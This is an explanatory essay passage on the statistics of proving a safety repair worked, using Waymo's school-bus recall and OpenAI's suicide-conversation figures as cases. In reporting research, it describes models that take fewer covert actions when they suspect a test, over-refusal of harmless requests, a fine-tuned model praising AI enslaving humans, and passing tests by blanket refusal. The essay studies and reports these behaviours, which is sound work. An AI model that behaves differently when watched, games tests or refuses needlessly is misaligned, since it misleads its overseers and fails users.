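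Deployed fleets have made that more feasible. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, they would drive 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. But Waymo changes its software many times in such a period, and strictly speaking, the miles driven by one version are evidence only about that version.

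Butler and Finelli reached a bleaker conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by running several independently written programs side by side. Butler and Finelli objected that this works only if the programs fail independently, which nobody could demonstrate either.

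Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that failure-free testing supports a forecast roughly as long as the test itself. If all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about even.

The objection to independent programs also applies to output filters. Suppose engineers test a model 1,000 times and its filter 1,000 times, and neither fails. Multiplying the two limits of 0.3% gives a combined rate below nine in a million, but only if the model and filter fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a result from 2020 that doesn't assume independence. For a system that fails only when both parts fail, it adds the numbers of tests together, giving a limit of 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, about 170 times the multiplied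 figure. The caution is justified for chatbots because conversations that make a model fail, such as a request presented as fiction, can easily fool the filter too. Engineers should test the model and filter together, on the same conversations.

### How long to watch after the release

The same formula applies to monitoring, with time in place of trials. If a fault used to cause ten known cases a year, or 0.19 a week, and nothing has really improved, the chance of *w* weeks without a known case is e^(−0.19*w*). That chance falls to 5% after about 16 weeks, and a shorter clean record is too likely to be luck.

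| Cases before the repair | Clean time needed to say that the rate has fallen |
|---|---|
| 1.5 a week | 2 weeks |
| 10 a year | 16 weeks |
| 4 a year | 9 months |
| 1 a year | 3 years |

These times assume that exposure and reporting stay the same. If half the users leave after bad publicity, the wait doubles. A lower rate may also still be too high. A repair that cut ten cases a year to five would have a 21% chance of producing 16 weeks without a case.

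No developer can wait three years to learn whether it has prevented a death that would otherwise happen about once a year, so it should monitor dangerous replies, which are more common and come earlier. If reviewers were finding 100 of them a week and now find 50, a week or two is enough to see the difference.

A full halt produces no evidence that a repair has worked, because the model can't fail while nobody is using it. Engineers can get some of that evidence safely by having the repaired model write replies to recent real messages without sending the replies to anyone. After that, they have to restore access in stages and watch for failures.

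### Why these sums flatter language models

Every calculation so far treats the trials as independent draws from real use, and for language models they usually aren't.

If a test collects 100 replies to each of 30 prompts and none of the 3,000 replies is dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of dangerous replies. But replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 replies are equivalent to about 144 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2%. Even that limit is rough with only 30 prompts, and adding prompts would help far more than adding replies to the same prompts.

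The test prompts may also not represent real use. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations on OpenAI's own systems and still underestimated one fault about 21-fold, so an invented test set could easily be less accurate. Running more trials doesn't correct this error. A company can run three million trials on short questions without a failure and learn almost nothing about how the chatbot treats someone who has been talking to it for hours.

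Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI has admitted and Moore and colleagues have measured, so each test should be a whole conversation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites recent work that estimates the chance that a conversation of a set number of turns ends in a catastrophic reply. The estimate holds only for the kind of conversation the researchers specified.

Models can also recognise tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. In one model, o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied the models' awareness of being tested, the models took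 fewer covert actions the more aware they were. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. Tests that use suicidal conversations written by engineers could overstate an improvement in the same way if the model recognises them as tests.

An update can make earlier evidence obsolete. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour changed within two months under the same name. If a developer promises 16 weeks of monitoring and releases a new version in week five, it has to restart the 16 weeks or show that the new version behaves the same way on the old tests.

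### When the repair causes a new problem

Retraining a model to behave better in one respect can make it worse in others. The best-known example is refusing harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested 32 models on toxic prompts and on innocent ones that sound dangerous. Models that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the innocent ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. A refusal can also fail someone in distress. A chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with only a hotline number would do well in many safety tests, but it might leave a desperate person feeling dismissed.

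In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found another drawback. Training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but less accurate on reasoning tests, and the training data that improved safety the most also reduced accuracy the most.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, including praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans. The training examples were harmful, so the result doesn't show that safety training has the same effect. Even so, engineers can't limit their checks to the behaviour they meant to change.

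Filters don't change the model's weights, so their side effects are easier to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters placed on the input and output of a Claude model to block help with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. The success rate of automated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by about 24%. Few safety repairs are reported with figures this complete. But the filters targeted content that is fairly easy to recognise. Harm in a supportive conversation may depend on what the chatbot left out, which is harder for a filter to catch.

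### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall is the closest real test of these ideas. The whole fleet ran learned software with the same fault, Waymo quickly issued a remote repair, and cameras recorded what happened next.

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars drove so many miles.

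#### The cause that Waymo found

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a 20 August software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on. The fault was therefore a side effect of a change to another part of the system.

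A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

That explanation was specific and plausible but may have been incomplete. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported 19 filmed violations in one Texas school district between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had found. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, that release didn't cause them.

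#### The request to stop at school hours

On 5 November, as the installation began, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Five more violations followed. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied with a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). They counted an average of 1.5 violations a week and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law.

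The five violations show that Waymo gave its assurance too early. They don't prove that the fix failed, because all 19 violations happened by 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software.

Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

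Waymo may have been right about human drivers. The district's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, almost all by people, though people also meet far more buses than Waymo's cars do. But the district had asked whether the repair worked, and a comparison with human drivers doesn't show that.

Waymo could not have given the guarantee that the district wanted, but it could have offered to put a human driver in each car during school hours for two school weeks. At 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would have been enough to conclude that the rate had fallen. Waymo later accepted a comparable limit when it restricted freeway driving while it worked on another recall.

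#### Violations after the fix

The clean record lasted less than two school weeks. On 1 December a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports two or three more violations after that, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

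The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

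The November repair could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this incident. A person serving as Waymo's backstop helped cause it by telling the software that the bus wasn't loading, so the software no longer had to conclude that it was blocking the bus. An AI company that sends worrying conversations to human reviewers has the same weakness if those reviewers are hurried or see only part of the conversation.

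Austin had about five and a half school weeks between 17 November and mid-January, allowing for holidays. At the old rate, the expected number of violations in that time was about eight, and Austin recorded five. If the fix had made no improvement, the chance of five or fewer would be about 17%, so those weeks can't show whether the fix lowered the rate.

The Texas Tribune (2026) put the total at 25 in early March. It had barely risen in almost two months, when the old rate would have added about a dozen. Something had improved, but only two months after Waymo finished the update. Waymo had also collected new data on the district's buses in December, so the November software can't be credited with all of the improvement.

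#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. Most of the incidents the agency counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It also welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

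Both statements can be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA counted incidents for almost a year after the fix. If 40% of the incidents came in the first two months and 60% in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. The public can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

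Waymo's clean record since March is decent evidence that the fix worked. Excluding the summer holidays, the record covers roughly 22 school weeks. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about one citation every seven weeks, compared with 1.5 a week in Austin alone before the fix. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and a district that sends tickets, and the first event that Waymo linked to the fault led to no citation. The company should publish how many buses its cars pass per thousand they encounter, for each software version.

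### OpenAI's figures against the five meanings

OpenAI has published more numbers about suicidal conversations than most of its competitors. In October 2025 it estimated that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, by 65% in those about psychosis or mania, and by 80% in those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot.

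The October report didn't cover replay and gave no results for the conversations in the lawsuits. The Raine transcripts were partly under seal, but OpenAI could still have replayed the conversations privately and told the court the results.

OpenAI reported a 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies but published neither the starting rate nor a limit on the rate. If 5% of 1.8 million suicidal users had been receiving an unsatisfactory reply each week, the number would fall from 90,000 to 31,500. If the starting rate was 0.5%, it would fall from 9,000 to 3,150. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found smaller reductions, of 39% to 52%, although they used a different baseline and harder cases. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations, the test most relevant to the deaths. One failure in 20 would be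 far too many if ordinary long conversations went as badly as the difficult ones in the test.

OpenAI did not claim to have removed a cause. Its admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations does not explain why they weaken. As a backstop, ChatGPT now sent some sensitive conversations to a more careful model, but the October figures did not include how many sensitive conversations the routing missed.

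Later results help with side effects. OpenAI had promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for new models. Its system card for GPT-5.2, a safety document published with the model in December 2025, gives the share of replies to difficult prompts that were not unsafe:

| Test | Instant version, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Thinking version, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
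| Self-harm | 92.5% to 93.8% | 93.7% to 96.3% |
| Mental health | 88.3% to 99.5% | 68.4% to 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% to 93.8% | 78.5% to 95.5% |

Five of the six scores rose, and the small fall in the sixth could be noise. The 68.4% is more worrying, because OpenAI released GPT-5.1 the month after its October report. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the October gains were lost, but a user who switched to GPT-5.1 could not assume they had carried over.

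Outside researchers have also found improvement. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence much more often than the chatbots in the original logs, though some of that rise may come from the replay itself. It still failed to do so in more than a third of the relevant replies. OpenAI can fairly say that its models handle these conversations better, but it has not published enough to say that the fault is fixed. To its credit, it claimed only improvement in its October report.

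### What a claim of "fixed" should state

A developer that wants to bring a model back after a death should have to fill in six items. The numbers here are only examples:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure class | Any reply that encourages suicide, gives a method or helps to write a note, for a user who has shown signs of suicidal intent |
| Limit | Fewer than one such reply per million |
| Confidence | 95%, with the number of trials fixed in advance and every failed attempt reported |
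| Test population | Recent real conversations, including very long ones and ones with stored memory, plus reworded versions of the fatal log |
| Monitoring period | 16 weeks on one model version, with a weekly count of dangerous replies |
| Outside check | Testers whom the company did not choose, using prompts it has not seen |

The failure class should describe what happens to the user, whatever the cause. Waymo's recall covered cars that moved because their software classified them as in the way. The school district cared about cars that passed buses, and that wider class would have included the remote assistant's mistake.

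The limit on the rate of dangerous replies should depend on how many high-risk messages the model receives. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. At two billion messages a day, that is seven million such messages a week. A limit of one dangerous reply per million would still allow seven a week, and one per 100,000 would allow 70. The company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether that is acceptable.

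Three million trials is only about three days of such messages, and grading the replies is the harder part. Software has to read nearly all of them, and if it wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, clinicians have about 3,000 to check. If it misses a fifth of the dangerous replies, finding none supports a limit of only 1.25 in a million, so the claim should include the software's error rates. A small developer with little traffic could not meet this standard, but it could state a higher limit and serve fewer people, since the same rate does less harm with fewer users.

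A company could still pass the tests by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, so the outside testers should also measure how well the chatbot helps people who need to talk, both before and after the repair. If the weekly count rises above the limit during monitoring, the company should restore the fallback model without holding another meeting.
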